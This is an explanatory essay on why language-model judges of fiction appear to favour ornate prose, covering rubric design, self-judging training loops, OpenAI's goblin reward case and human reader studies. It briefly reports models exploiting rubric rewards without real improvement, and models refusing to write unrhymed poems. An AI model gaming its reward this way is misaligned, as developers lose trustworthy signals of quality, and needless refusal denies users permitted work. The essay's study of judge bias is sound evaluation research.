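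GPT-3.5's ratings of the human-written stories correlated with people's at 0.40, while those of Sonnet, the newer model, correlated at only 0.16. All four people gave full marks to a joke in plain prose about a couple on a cruise who find that each has been planning to murder the other. GPT-3.5 gave it 2 out of 5 and Sonnet gave it 4. Among its own stories, GPT-3.5 gave full marks to one in which a girl's organ playing makes the air "shimmer with newfound vitality". Haim and colleagues remark that GPT-3.5's favourites are picturesque and full of emotional adjectives. Although they didn't measure this, their impression is the closest the study comes to evidence about ornament.

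Both models also rated their own stories higher than the human ones. GPT-3.5's stories averaged 121 words, the human stories 71, and Sonnet's 54, so a preference for longer stories can't explain Sonnet's ratings. No people rated the machine stories, so we can't rule out that they were better. Alternatively, Sonnet may favor the way models write.

### Ornament or machine authorship?

A liking for machine-written text is the main rival to ornateness bias as an explanation of these results. Machine stories tend to be more ornate, so a judge that favours either one will usually appear to favour the other. The equation from the first section needs another term:

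score = a × quality + b × ornateness + c × machine + error

"Machine" is 1 if a model wrote the story and 0 if a person did, so c is the bonus a judge gives machine-written text regardless of ornament. Suppose a judge adds one point for machine authorship and nothing for ornament. Suppose also that all the stories are equally good, half are by models, and the machine stories are on average one standard deviation more ornate than the human ones. If we leave authorship out of the analysis, we will estimate that each standard deviation of ornament adds 0.2 points, though the true effect is zero.

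The regression by Ismayilzada and colleagues combines human and machine stories but has no term for authorship, so a preference for machine text could explain some or all of the 0.42 coefficient for different words. Conversely, researchers who find that a judge scores machine stories higher, but don't measure how ornate those stories are, may mistake a bias toward ornate prose for a preference for machine text.

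*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) shows the problem especially clearly. It compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. 115 people, ranging from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. One language-model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did the same, rating each quality in a separate request so that one score wouldn't influence the next. Neither the people nor the judge was told who wrote each story.

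The judge gave every machine story a perfect 5 for six of the 11 qualities: effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and overall creativity. The table shows average scores for five of the 11.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
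| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

On novelty, the judge put the machine stories 0.70 points ahead. People put them 0.15 ahead, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. This is good evidence that the judge favours something about the machine stories that these readers valued less. For overall creativity, though, the judge's gap of 0.10 is almost the same as the readers' 0.11. The judge gave nearly every story close to full marks, so its scores had no room to show a larger gap. It also gave 5 to every story by five different models, so its scores can't be used to rank those models.

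Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. If authorship is the cause, the judge must be rewarding a style that models from different companies share. That style may include ornament, since the judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration. Its instructions defined elaboration as richness of detail, with "vivid descriptions and complexity". People's creativity scores correlated more strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and value.

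That finding comes close to showing an ornateness bias, but the scores behind it vary little. The machine stories all scored 5 for both creativity and elaboration, and the 100 human stories together fell only about ten points short of the maximum of 500 for creativity. Elaboration can also be useful detail rather than ornament, as with the shoe full of sand.

Another result suggests that the judge does not reward rare words for being rare. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. The judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all 11 qualities, including originality. A word like "lachrymose" usually raises perplexity, so a judge that rewarded rare words should have given these stories higher scores. The judge may instead reward familiar kinds of ornament, such as air that shimmers. But spelling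 mistakes and clumsy grammar also raise perplexity, and they are more common in stories by amateur writers, which may explain some of the low scores. Among the machine stories alone, the link between perplexity and scores was very weakly positive.

The human side of the comparison has weaknesses too. Each story got about two ratings, and the readers included both experts and members of the general public. The human and machine stories answered different prompts, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% of them were native Italian speakers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read one in Italian was partly judging Gemini's prose. The translation could have hidden a stylistic difference that the model judge noticed.

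A better analysis would compare ornate and plain stories separately for human-written and model-written work. If ornate stories scored higher than equally good plain ones in both groups, whether a human or a model wrote them couldn't explain the difference. Heilig's experiment with the man in the rain avoids the problem because he wrote all the versions himself.

### Recognising good and bad phrases

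The evidence so far concerns scores for whole texts. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual phrases, with results more favourable to model judges. In the study, 26 professional writers closely read short passages, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half by models. They decided whether each of 2,783 expressions made sense on its own, fitted its context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests.

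The writers distinguished ornament that works from ornament that doesn't. One praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as a vivid physical metaphor that also hints at what is coming. The writers rejected a line by GPT-5 in which someone says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". That phrase is also figurative, but it doesn't fit its passage.

Unusual wording was a poor guide to what the writers considered creative. Even among the quarter of expressions whose word sequences were rarest in a huge collection of text, about 91% of the writers' verdicts were that the expression wasn't creative. In passages by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, more unusual expressions were also less likely to fit the context. The researchers found no such link in the human passages. A judge that always rewarded rare phrasing would therefore make more mistakes with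 these models' writing than with published authors' writing.

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether leading models could find the expressions that the writers had marked. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses some of those expressions or marks others. For novel expressions, GPT-5 scored about 41, compared with 9.6 for choosing phrases at random. For expressions that didn't fit their context, it scored 13.5, compared with 2.3 at random.

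GPT-5 did much better than chance at both tasks, so it could detect some bad phrasing. It still missed most of what the writers objected to or objected to things they had accepted. A professional writer wouldn't score 100 either, because that would require matching every annotator's personal opinion, and there is no human F1 score for comparison. But GPT-5 scored lower on the second task. It is more reliable at recognizing that a metaphor is fresh than at recognizing that the same metaphor doesn't belong, which suggests how purple prose could get past a judge with otherwise quite good taste.

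The researchers also applied GPT-5 to a separate collection of 450 comparisons, in which three expert writers had chosen between imitations of famous authors written by trained writers and by models. The experts were more likely to choose passages in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word (odds ratio 1.88). The number of badly fitting expressions it found didn't predict their choices.

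This is evidence that a model's judgments can agree with expert taste. It also shows that a preference for fresh expression isn't always a bias, because experts share it. However, GPT-5 had a narrower task than most judges. It had examples of the writers' annotations and marked particular phrases, which the researchers then counted. A judge that scores a whole story out of ten may use its knowledge of good phrasing less well.

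### Why one figure is 43% and another is 73%

Fein and colleagues found much higher agreement than Surge did. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from the same model family as EQ-Bench's grader, on LitBench, their collection of paired Reddit stories. It chose the story with more upvotes 73% of the time. Some of the 30-point gap comes from how the results were reported, because the LitBench figure is an average over 2,480 pairs and Surge's is a low point. The two studies also used different texts and different people.

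LitBench pairs human-written stories that differ clearly in votes. Hemingway-bench compares models with each other, and the best ones write at a similar level, so many of its pairs are probably closer in quality. A judge's preference for machine text has little effect when people wrote all the stories. Human-written stories may also vary less in ornament, because models trained to please judges can produce far more of it than most amateur writers do.

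A model judge's agreement with expert readers can vary widely with the texts, even if the judge always applies the same preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had graduate-trained writers and three models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from a prompt, expert readers preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained models on the 50 authors' complete works, the experts preferred the machine version in 62%. A judge that always chose the machine version would have agreed with the experts 17% of the time before this training and 62% after it.

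Fein and colleagues' best reward model also did worse on machine stories than on human ones. It predicted the votes for new Reddit stories with 78% accuracy. They then used it to pick the best and worst of 64 stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for each of 40 prompts. Paid readers chose the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time. The readers were different as well as the stories, so this doesn't isolate the effect of machine text, but it shows that a reward model's accuracy on Reddit stories doesn't guarantee its accuracy on a leaderboard of models.

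Skilled readers also disagree with each other, which limits how often a model can agree with them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports how much readers agreed about which of two excerpts was better written, with a kappa of 0.41 for readers with graduate training in writing and 0.08 for other college-educated readers. If each excerpt in a pair wins about equally often, two trained readers would make the same choice about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. A grader as good as another professional would therefore score roughly 70% on Surge's test, not 100%. By that standard 43% is still very low, but the shortfall is smaller than it first appears.

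Reddit votes combine many readers' opinions, which makes them a steadier standard for a judge to match, but they measure popularity rather than professional opinion. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were hard to finish because of a confusing plot or strange word choice. A judge can predict many of these votes from a story's plot and humour, even if it can't distinguish controlled prose from overwritten prose.

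Voters may also share some of the judge's taste for ornament. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group of readers, most of them without literary training, who prioritize both readability and rich language. If Reddit's voters resemble that group, some of the 73% agreement may come from a shared bias. But some stories with strange wording lost, which suggests that this taste has limits. To separate the effect of the readers from the effect of the texts, researchers would need professional writers to judge the Reddit pairs and Reddit readers to judge Surge's, with the same grader and prompt for both.

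## Why would a judge reward ornate prose?

A judge might reward ornate prose for at least five reasons. Ornament is easy to spot, a rubric can give credit for it more than once, the request may encourage it, it may resemble the judge's own writing, and training may have made the judge favor it. More than one reason could apply to the same judge. The cause matters because a better rubric won't remove a preference that came from training. There is little direct evidence about the causes, but experiments could distinguish them because the explanations predict different results.

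### Ornament as an easy sign of skill

A metaphor takes up one phrase, so a judge can notice it without following the story. Pace is harder to assess because it depends on how much happens over several pages. Restraint is harder still, since the evidence for it is what the writer left out. A judge that is poor at assessing pace and restraint might rely on ornament instead. This could work fairly well with human writers, because someone who can invent a striking metaphor is probably better than average at building a scene. That connection doesn't hold for language models, which can produce hundreds of striking phrases whether or not the scene works.

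GPT-5 was better at finding expressions that professional writers had marked as fresh than ones they had marked as not belonging, which fits this account. The reasoning that DeepSeek R1 wrote while rating 30 texts for Moëll also fits. It called the best texts "masterful", "evocative" and "resonant", and the weakest "casual", "limited" and "basic". Clear, accurate news reports got only about 6 out of 10. Moëll concludes that the model rewards visible signs of deliberate craft and gives little credit for merely avoiding errors.

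The same texts are evidence against a simpler version of the idea, that the judge rewards any difficult language. The news reports had the hardest language, with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.2 compared with 7.2 for the literary passages, but they scored lower.

Judges seem to reward style outside fiction too. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tested judges on scientific ideas written in different styles and found that the style swayed them, when they should have relied on the content. A special taste in fiction can't explain this result, since a research proposal doesn't need atmosphere, but a general habit of treating polish as merit could.

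If judges use ornament as a substitute for harder judgments, their bias should be largest when they have little other information, as when they see a single paragraph without the rest of the story. The bias should shrink if they first have to list what happens in each scene and what the reader learns from it. Heilig found that "reasoning" features didn't stop GPT from praising nonsense, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a model can reason at length without checking whether a sentence makes sense.

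### One metaphor, several rewards

A rubric can overpay for ornament even when each criterion is reasonable. In the simplest scheme that Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe, the total score is a weighted sum,

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where r is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight (0.2 each) to imagery, originality, atmosphere, plot and pace. A metaphor that earns an extra half-point on each of the first three raises the total by 0.3. To cancel that, the judge would have to take 1.5 points off for pace, which is a lot for one slow sentence.

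Rubrics of this kind are older than language models. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a fiction rubric with nine elements, including "image" and "mood and atmosphere". Its designers had creative-writing professors review it. The paper also describes a scale whose highest level is "metaphoric". The word here refers to abstract structure, not figures of speech, but a language model that saw only the label could easily misread it.

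Developers now have models write the criteria as well as apply them. The prompt in *UniCreative* (2026) tells a model to design five criteria for each request. For novels and stories, it suggests "immersive atmosphere" along with plot, character and pacing. For poems and slogans, it suggests emotional and visual impact, aesthetic appeal and uniqueness, but also conciseness. *R2-Write* (2026) has a model choose six to eight criteria and stress creativity and appropriateness for creative tasks. Both prompts therefore include criteria that could restrain ornament, such as pacing and appropriateness, but their effect depends on how well the judge can assess them.

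The scoring procedure may add to the effect. *Writer-R1* (2026), which uses rubric scores as a training reward, has the judge score and comment on each criterion in turn within one response. After praising a metaphor under one criterion, the judge may give a higher score on the next. Tutone and colleagues avoided this by making a separate request for each quality, but their judge still gave almost everything full marks.

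Rubrics can't be the whole cause, because Heilig asked only for a rating of literary quality. A rubric that asks for plainness may also not be enough to prevent ornament. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a rubric called "Plain Narrative", which calls for restraint and "short, plain sentences". One of their sample outputs is titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and opens with an alpine wind that "ceased its whisper". This is only one sample, and the judge may have rewarded it because the rubric also asks for evocative sensory details.

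A developer can test this explanation by adding a metaphor and checking which scores change. If only the scores for imagery and atmosphere rise, the rubric's structure is inflating the total, and merging criteria can fix it. If the plot score also rises, though the plot is the same, the judge has a broader bias that changing the weights won't remove.

### What the request implies

Asking which essay should win a writing competition may get a different answer from asking which explains its subject better. Models learn from text in which the phrase "literary quality" probably appears more often near lyrical prose than near good instruction manuals.

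Jonas Moman, in *What is good writing?*, tested this informally on essays, mostly with Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro and Claude Sonnet. He borrowed a prompt from a contest that used language models as judges. It tells the model that it is judging a writing contest and must score two essays from 0 to 10. The only criteria are that a typical entry gets 5 and that scores of 8 or more are for essays that "genuinely surprised you".

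Moman found that the models treated the essay as an art form. They marked analytical essays down for simple language, even when the subject was so complicated that lyrical language would have made it harder to follow. Smaller models and models with less time to think favored artistic qualities most. Larger reasoning models gave more credit for analysis but still put a lot of weight on expressive prose.

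Moman's account is one careful reader's observation, and he published neither scores nor a count of the essays. He also asked the models to justify their verdicts, and such justifications can mislead. DeepSeek, for example, praised vocabulary that barely affected its scores. Most importantly, he reports no comparison with a prompt that left out the contest, so the contest may not have caused the taste he observed. He notes that the line about surprise probably favours novelty, and he suspects that people share much of this taste.

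Another of his findings fits the first explanation better. The reasoning models greatly overrated formal notation. They rated a simple idea expressed in notation above a complex idea explored well in ordinary words. Notation isn't lyrical, but it is an easy sign of skill in analytical writing, as metaphor is in fiction.

In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a library of 200 constraints that a story might follow and had them choose under basic, quality-focused and creativity-focused instructions. The models consistently favored constraints on style over those on events, characters and setting, and changing the instructions made little difference. This counts against the idea that a phrase in the prompt creates the taste for ornate prose. But the models were choosing constraints, not judging finished stories, and a constraint on style can call for plain prose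 as well as ornate.

A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show a judge the same pairs of stories twice, asking once which should win a literary prize and once which a reader would be more likely to finish. If the lighthouse version of the kettle scene wins only when the judge is asked about the prize, the wording of the request is causing the preference.

### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

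A language model can easily predict text that resembles its own writing, and a judge model might score such text higher because it is predictable. Since many models write ornate fiction, such a judge would favour ornate stories even without a preference for ornament itself.

This explanation fits the high scores that judges give to machine-written stories and the lower scores that Llama gave to stories with less predictable wording. It fits Heilig's nonsense less well. "Eschaton pooling in existential void" looks like an improbable phrase for any model, although such phrases may be more predictable to a model that often writes strange prose than to a person.

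*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) and *The human-authorship halo* (2025) report that labels naming an author also bias model judges. A blind comparison has no labels, so any preference for the judge's own kind of writing must come from the words.

If judges reward ornate prose because it resembles their own writing, different judges should prefer different kinds of ornament. Each should prefer metaphors typical of its own model family to those of a rival family or an unknown human novelist. A judge trained to write plainly should prefer plain stories. If it still preferred ornate ones, resemblance couldn't be the reason.

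### A taste learned in training

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training, often on the preferences of people or other models. Raters who compare two stories quickly may choose the one that impresses them at first glance, so the model learns to write that way. When the same model acts as a judge, it may score other texts by the same standard.

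Preference training also narrows a model's range. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes severe cases, including models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. This could explain why the ornament in machine fiction is so uniform. Training might leave a model with only the few impressive styles that were preferred most often.

To test whether post-training created the taste for ornate prose, researchers could compare a model with its version from before preference training. If both favour the lighthouse sentence equally, the taste came from the text the model was first trained on or from the task. The earlier version wouldn't follow instructions well, but researchers could show it a few worked comparisons and measure the probability it gives to each answer.

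### The eyeball kick

The most detailed argument that training produces this style is nostalgebraist's March 2025 blog post *hydrogen jukeboxes*. The title, a phrase from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, joins two unrelated things. nostalgebraist also borrows Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy stylistic move that catches the reader's attention at once.

The post began with DeepSeek R1, which was surprisingly good at fiction and had a style that looked literary, at least on the surface. But it repeated the same few tricks until they became exhausting. Then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a story by an unreleased model that he called good at creative writing. The novelist Jeanette Winterson liked the story, but Nostalgebraist didn't, and he gave R1 the same prompt for comparison. He thought R1's story was also poor, but less annoying.

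Nostalgebraist was struck more by how similar the two stories were. He listed tics that the unrelated models shared, with many examples of each. One is joining an abstract thing to a concrete or sensory one. In the OpenAI story, emotions are "dyed and draped over sentences", and absence and latency are like "characters who drink tea in empty kitchens". In another machine-written story, a jar of a boy's laughter shatters and the sound lies on the floorboards "like liquid amber". He also quotes another writer, Coagulopath, who complains that R1 seems to pick its images from a stock of 20 or 30, such as shadows, echoes, whispers and rivers, and that its stories move so fast that nothing in them has any weight.

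The second complaint fits the idea that ornament is easier to produce and detect than pace. R1 produced plenty of striking phrases but couldn't slow the pace of its writing.

Nostalgebraist doubts that OpenAI copied DeepSeek. He guesses that the similarity is convergent evolution, and may simply be what happens when developers optimise for human judgments of "literary quality" in a generic, naive way. He points to a parallel in reasoning, where R1 and OpenAI's earlier model o1 both came to write "wait" and then change direction.

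The shared tics are good evidence that the two models had something in common, but they don't show that it was the reward. Both models may have learned from the same machine-written text on the web. The post's test of judges is also small. Nostalgebraist asked various language models which of the two stories was better, and they mostly agreed with him. This is some evidence that they judge well, but both stories were ornate, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have chosen either one over a good plain story.

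### Cheap tricks and untrained raters

*Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Alexander, 2026) builds a theory of taste on this description. Alexander argues that a model with little capacity, under strong pressure to perform well, will learn a few simple tricks that work on untrained readers. It needs only a short list of words that sound good and a formula for pairing a concrete thing with an abstract one. The result sounds literary for about half a second, until the reader notices that it means nothing. Alexander thinks both models probably learned this from human raters who had little training.

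Alexander compares this with an essay by a Kenyan writer whose prose readers mistake for ChatGPT's. The writer recalls a school-leaving exam in which a forty-minute composition could decide a child's future. Pupils memorised lists of "wow words" and wrote that somebody "strode purposefully" rather than "walked". Alexander suggests that people with limited English were writing for graders with limited English, and that the same limitation produces the style of language models. But according to the essay, teachers drilled pupils in rich vocabulary for years because the marking scheme rewarded it, which could have happened even if the graders' English was good.

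Alexander describes bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first but experienced readers are tired of. Good taste avoids those tricks so that readers can notice subtler patterns. If he is right, a language-model judge that reads each story in a separate request has an unusual disadvantage. Earlier stories about echoes and whispers aren't in its prompt, so the repetition can't affect its score. Researchers could test this by placing ten other stories by the same model in the prompt before asking for a score.

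The claim about capacity is doubtful, since R1 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was among the largest open models of its time. Professional writers also criticised strained phrases in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Larger models may have the capacity for subtler writing and still use crude tricks because those earn the reward.

When Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked lay judges to explain their choices between passages, they tended to praise writing that flowed well and was clear, concise and easy to follow. Experts mentioned metaphor, symbol and concrete images, and considered how these devices convey the theme. Raters with the preferences these lay judges described would have taught models to write plainly. However, people's explanations may not match what influenced their choices, and the raters who trained R1 or OpenAI's model may have worked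 faster or under different instructions.

The theory of taste also explains slop better than it explains purple prose. Overuse can make "shimmered" tiresome, but the lighthouse sentence obscures the clue of the warm kettle even on a first reading, so a judge that rewards it is making a mistake unrelated to boredom.

Alexander has his own doubts about expert taste. His small daughter gets more joy from a song about a train than he remembers ever getting from anything. He argues in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* that if critics rule out every easy trick and then every moderately easy one, only a few geniuses could make good art and only a few connoisseurs could enjoy it. By that argument, a judge that rewards flashy prose might serve ordinary readers well, at least until they have read a lot of it.

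### How selection adds ornament

A small bias in a judge can have large effects when developers use its scores to select stories or train models on them. Suppose a model writes four drafts, and a judge scores them with a weight of a = 1 on quality and b = 0.5 on ornateness. All the numbers here are invented.

| Draft | Quality | Ornateness | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 |
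| C | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The judge picks B, but an unbiased judge would have picked A, the best and plainest draft. The average draft has a quality of 6 and an ornateness of 4, so B is two points more ornate than average but no higher in quality.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the winners, and the next four drafts vary in the same way around the new average. Ornateness rises from 4 to 6, then to 8, then to 10, while quality stays at 6. After three rounds the average score has risen from 8 to 11, which a developer who watches only the score would see as steady progress.

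Not every set of drafts would turn out this way. If quality and ornateness vary independently, each follows a bell curve, and the judge makes no random errors, the winner of n drafts exceeds the average by

quality: E × a / √(a² + b²), ornateness: E × b / √(a² + b²),

where both are in standard deviations and E is the expected maximum of n random draws, about 1.03 for four drafts. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the winner is on average 0.92 standard deviations better and 0.46 more ornate. Selection by a biased judge can therefore improve stories and make them more purple at the same time. But if the drafts are all equally good, ornateness decides the winner alone, and the gain is the full 1.03 however small b is. The bias matters most when a model's drafts differ little in quality.

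Adding ornament eventually harms the story. Even then, adding more raises the judge's score as long as each extra point of ornateness lowers quality by less than b/a points, which is half a point with these numbers. A process that follows the score would therefore keep adding ornament well past the point where the story is best.

Training with a reward does something similar without discarding the losing drafts. In the method that *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's model, describes, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training subtracts their average reward, r̄, from each one's reward, r. It then adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

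(r − r̄ − τ log(p_new / p_old))²

p is the model's probability for the response, before and after the update, and τ controls how far the model can move. The quantity is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄)/τ. If the four invented scores were rewards and τ were 1, draft B would become about 2.7 times as likely and draft C about a third as likely. Draft A, the best of the four, has exactly the average reward, so training wouldn't make it more likely.

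If developers use the new, more ornate model as the next judge, or train the next judge on the winning stories, b may rise too, closing the loop. That step depends on the two explanations that link judging to writing, through resemblance or training. If a judge's taste doesn't depend on how it writes, the writing becomes more ornate but the judge's taste stays the same.

### What laboratories have disclosed

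The best-documented loop is described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

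In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage that personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problems. The words then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI describes a cycle in which some rewarded playful answers contained the words, the model started using them more often, and those outputs went into the examples for later training. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model overused the words too.

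This case shows that a reward can accidentally favour a type of metaphor and that the preference can pass from one model to the next. But it didn't involve a judge of fiction, and OpenAI had asked for playful language. Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than overwritten paragraphs, so a similar rise in purple prose could go unnoticed for longer.

Kimi K2 is closer to the loop in the example, because the same model wrote the responses and judged them. Moonshot first used a mixture of preference datasets to train the model to judge. The model then compared pairs of its own responses against several rubrics, and its rankings served as the reward for tasks with no checkable answer. *Kimi K2* lists creative writing among the areas that improved.

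Nothing in the published rubrics favors ornate prose. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) quotes the main ones, which reward succinct answers, natural conversation and a grounded tone. Others forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. They read like rules for a helpful chatbot. But Moonshot also used rubrics for particular contexts that it didn't publish, and it let the model weigh most of the rules against its own "internal priors", so the model's existing taste could still affect its judgments.

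Moonshot took two further precautions, but neither deals with ornament directly. It penalised responses above a length limit, which discourages padding but not a higher density of metaphors. It also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. Those results can correct the judge's reasoning, but there is no equivalent check for whether a metaphor works.

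In July 2025 K2 ranked first on EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard, which a model judges, but professional writers later ranked it near the bottom of theirs. We would expect this gap if self-judging during training had made K2's prose more ornate, but the gap doesn't prove that it did. Moonshot didn't publish a version trained without the self-judging, and K2 may have been just as ornate before that stage.

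Models also learn to exploit rubrics. Huang and colleagues found that theirs soon raised its reward on particular criteria without really improving. They examined the suspiciously high scores, wrote an extra rubric to penalise the tricks they found, and could then train for longer. Their final model gained about four points on EQ-Bench's creative-writing test. A language model grades that test too, so the gain doesn't rule out a preference shared by both judges.

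Heilig has suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write what other language models would rate highly rather than what people would find coherent. He also told AFP, in its story for The Star, that effects like this could pass through successive versions as companies have models judge each other's work, and that he had seen this in his tests. His suggestion about GPT-5 is still a hypothesis. A preference for nonsense that persists from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is consistent with training on other models' ratings, but also with human raters who liked flashy prose, or with a weakness that every version picked up from the same web text. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by checking its rewards for ornate fiction, as it checked them for goblins.

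## Do human readers fall for it too?

People do reward some empty or overwritten prose, though probably not all the kinds that language-model judges reward. In experiments, people have found random sentences profound and have enjoyed sentimental machine-written stories more than winning entries from a writing competition. But readers also think less of authors who use needlessly long words. None of these experiments tested whether people would score Heilig's nonsense as highly as GPT did.

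Whether human readers also overrate purple prose affects whose ratings can serve as the standard for a judge. If ordinary readers overrate it, a judge that predicts their votes perfectly will too.

### A weakness that people may share

Cambridge researcher Henry Shevlin agreed that Heilig's experiment showed a way to "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he told AFP, in its story for The Star, that it wasn't clear to him that humans are very different. He reasoned that almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases, so we should expect language models to have them too.

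That makes it plausible that people reward purple prose too, but doesn't prove it, because people and models may miss different flaws. A reader who is easily impressed by a confident tone might still notice that a corpus haemorrhaging through a cryptographic hash makes no sense.

Even if human readers share this weakness, it could do more harm in a language-model judge. Shevlin warned that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", and gave the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. A writer can easily test many drafts on a model until one scores well, and the same trick may then work wherever that model is the judge. Human reviewers differ more from one another, so a trick that impresses one may annoy another.

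### Profound nonsense and needless long words

The psychological research closest to Heilig's nonsense is *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, by Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015). They showed participants grammatical sentences made by arranging buzzwords at random, with no intended meaning. "Awareness unfolds infinite stillness" is an invented example of the type. The researchers use "pseudo-profound bullshit" to mean assertions that seem impressive and meaningful but are vacuous.

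According to Loxton's *I Don't Know WHAT You Mean* (2015), the researchers ran four surveys to find out why people react differently to such sentences. Some participants were more willing than others to judge them profound. One important reason may be a bias toward accepting statements as true, according to the University of Bath's *The pseudo, the profound and the pseudo-profound*.

So some people do find meaningless sentences profound. That doesn't show that they would enjoy a story written this way, since someone can find a sentence profound and still not want to read ten pages of similar writing.

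*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports three experiments that seem to show the opposite. Oppenheimer varied the complexity of texts, and readers judged a writer less intelligent when the text was more complex. In one experiment, he used a thesaurus to replace simple words with needlessly flowery ones, and 71 students evaluated the results (Neatorama, *The consequence of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity*, 2009). The students rated the writer as less intelligent as the language became grander.

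Most of the 110 Stanford undergraduates in a poll admitted to using complicated language in an essay to sound more intelligent, according to Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated*.

A thesaurus often supplies a word with slightly the wrong meaning, so the 71 students may have been penalising misused words rather than grand ones. Another of Oppenheimer's experiments helps rule this out. He took a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words and replaced every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Any errors from the thesaurus were now in the simpler version, but readers still thought better of its author.

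The two sets of findings are compatible because the texts differed. Readers of Oppenheimer's texts could notice that long words made the meaning harder to understand, whereas Pennycook's sentences had no meaning, which left readers free to supply one. The words differ too, since buzzwords are familiar and quick to read, while needlessly long words slow readers down.

The sentence about the kettle from the first section can go wrong in both ways. "The kettle retained residual calefaction" replaces an ordinary word for warmth with a rare one, and readers like Oppenheimer's would probably think less of the writer. "Warmth is how a kettle remembers" uses only easy words, and some readers would find it deep, although they couldn't tell from it whether this kettle is warm.

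Heilig's most extreme version combines a rare word ("eschaton") with vague grandeur ("existential void"). Oppenheimer's results suggest that people would mark it down, but Pennycook's suggest that some would admire it. Only human ratings of the same sentences could show which reaction is more common.

### What readers mean by "literary"

Heilig asked GPT to rate literary quality, and people may also associate "literary quality" with elaborate language. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, asked 48 people to read 250-word fragments of eight Dutch novels and rate how literary each was on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't define "literary". They removed the novels' titles and authors' names, and reduced the main characters' names to initials. Participants explained each rating and could cite a phrase that had influenced it.

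Most of the explanations concerned style and shared the idea that elaborate, sophisticated language is more literary. Several participants cited the same sentence as highly literary. Its English translation includes "the grinning, wet shining zen of dumb objects".

Striking language didn't always raise the rating, though. In one fragment, a woman watching some children notices that her jaws are moving and thinks, "I am Mrs Pacman." One participant gave the fragment 6 out of 7 partly because this passage was surprising. Another gave it 1, citing the same passage and calling the fragment a hodgepodge of old-fashioned words and modern imagery. Readers agreed on which phrases stood out, but not always on whether those phrases made the text more literary.

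A reader can also find a passage literary without thinking it good, rating it 7 out of 7 for literariness but not wanting to keep reading. If GPT learned from people that literary writing is elaborate, some of its preference for ornament may be a reasonable response to Heilig's question. That would explain a higher score when a flat sentence gains a metaphor, but it wouldn't justify a high score for a passage with no discernible events.

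A machine can pick up such associations without understanding a book. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen describe earlier work in which a program accounted for 61% of the variation in novels' literary ratings using only features of the text, such as word pairs and fragments of sentence structure. The ratings came from a survey of about 14,000 Dutch readers. The program may have learned to recognise genres as well as quality, since these readers tended to rate thrillers as less literary.

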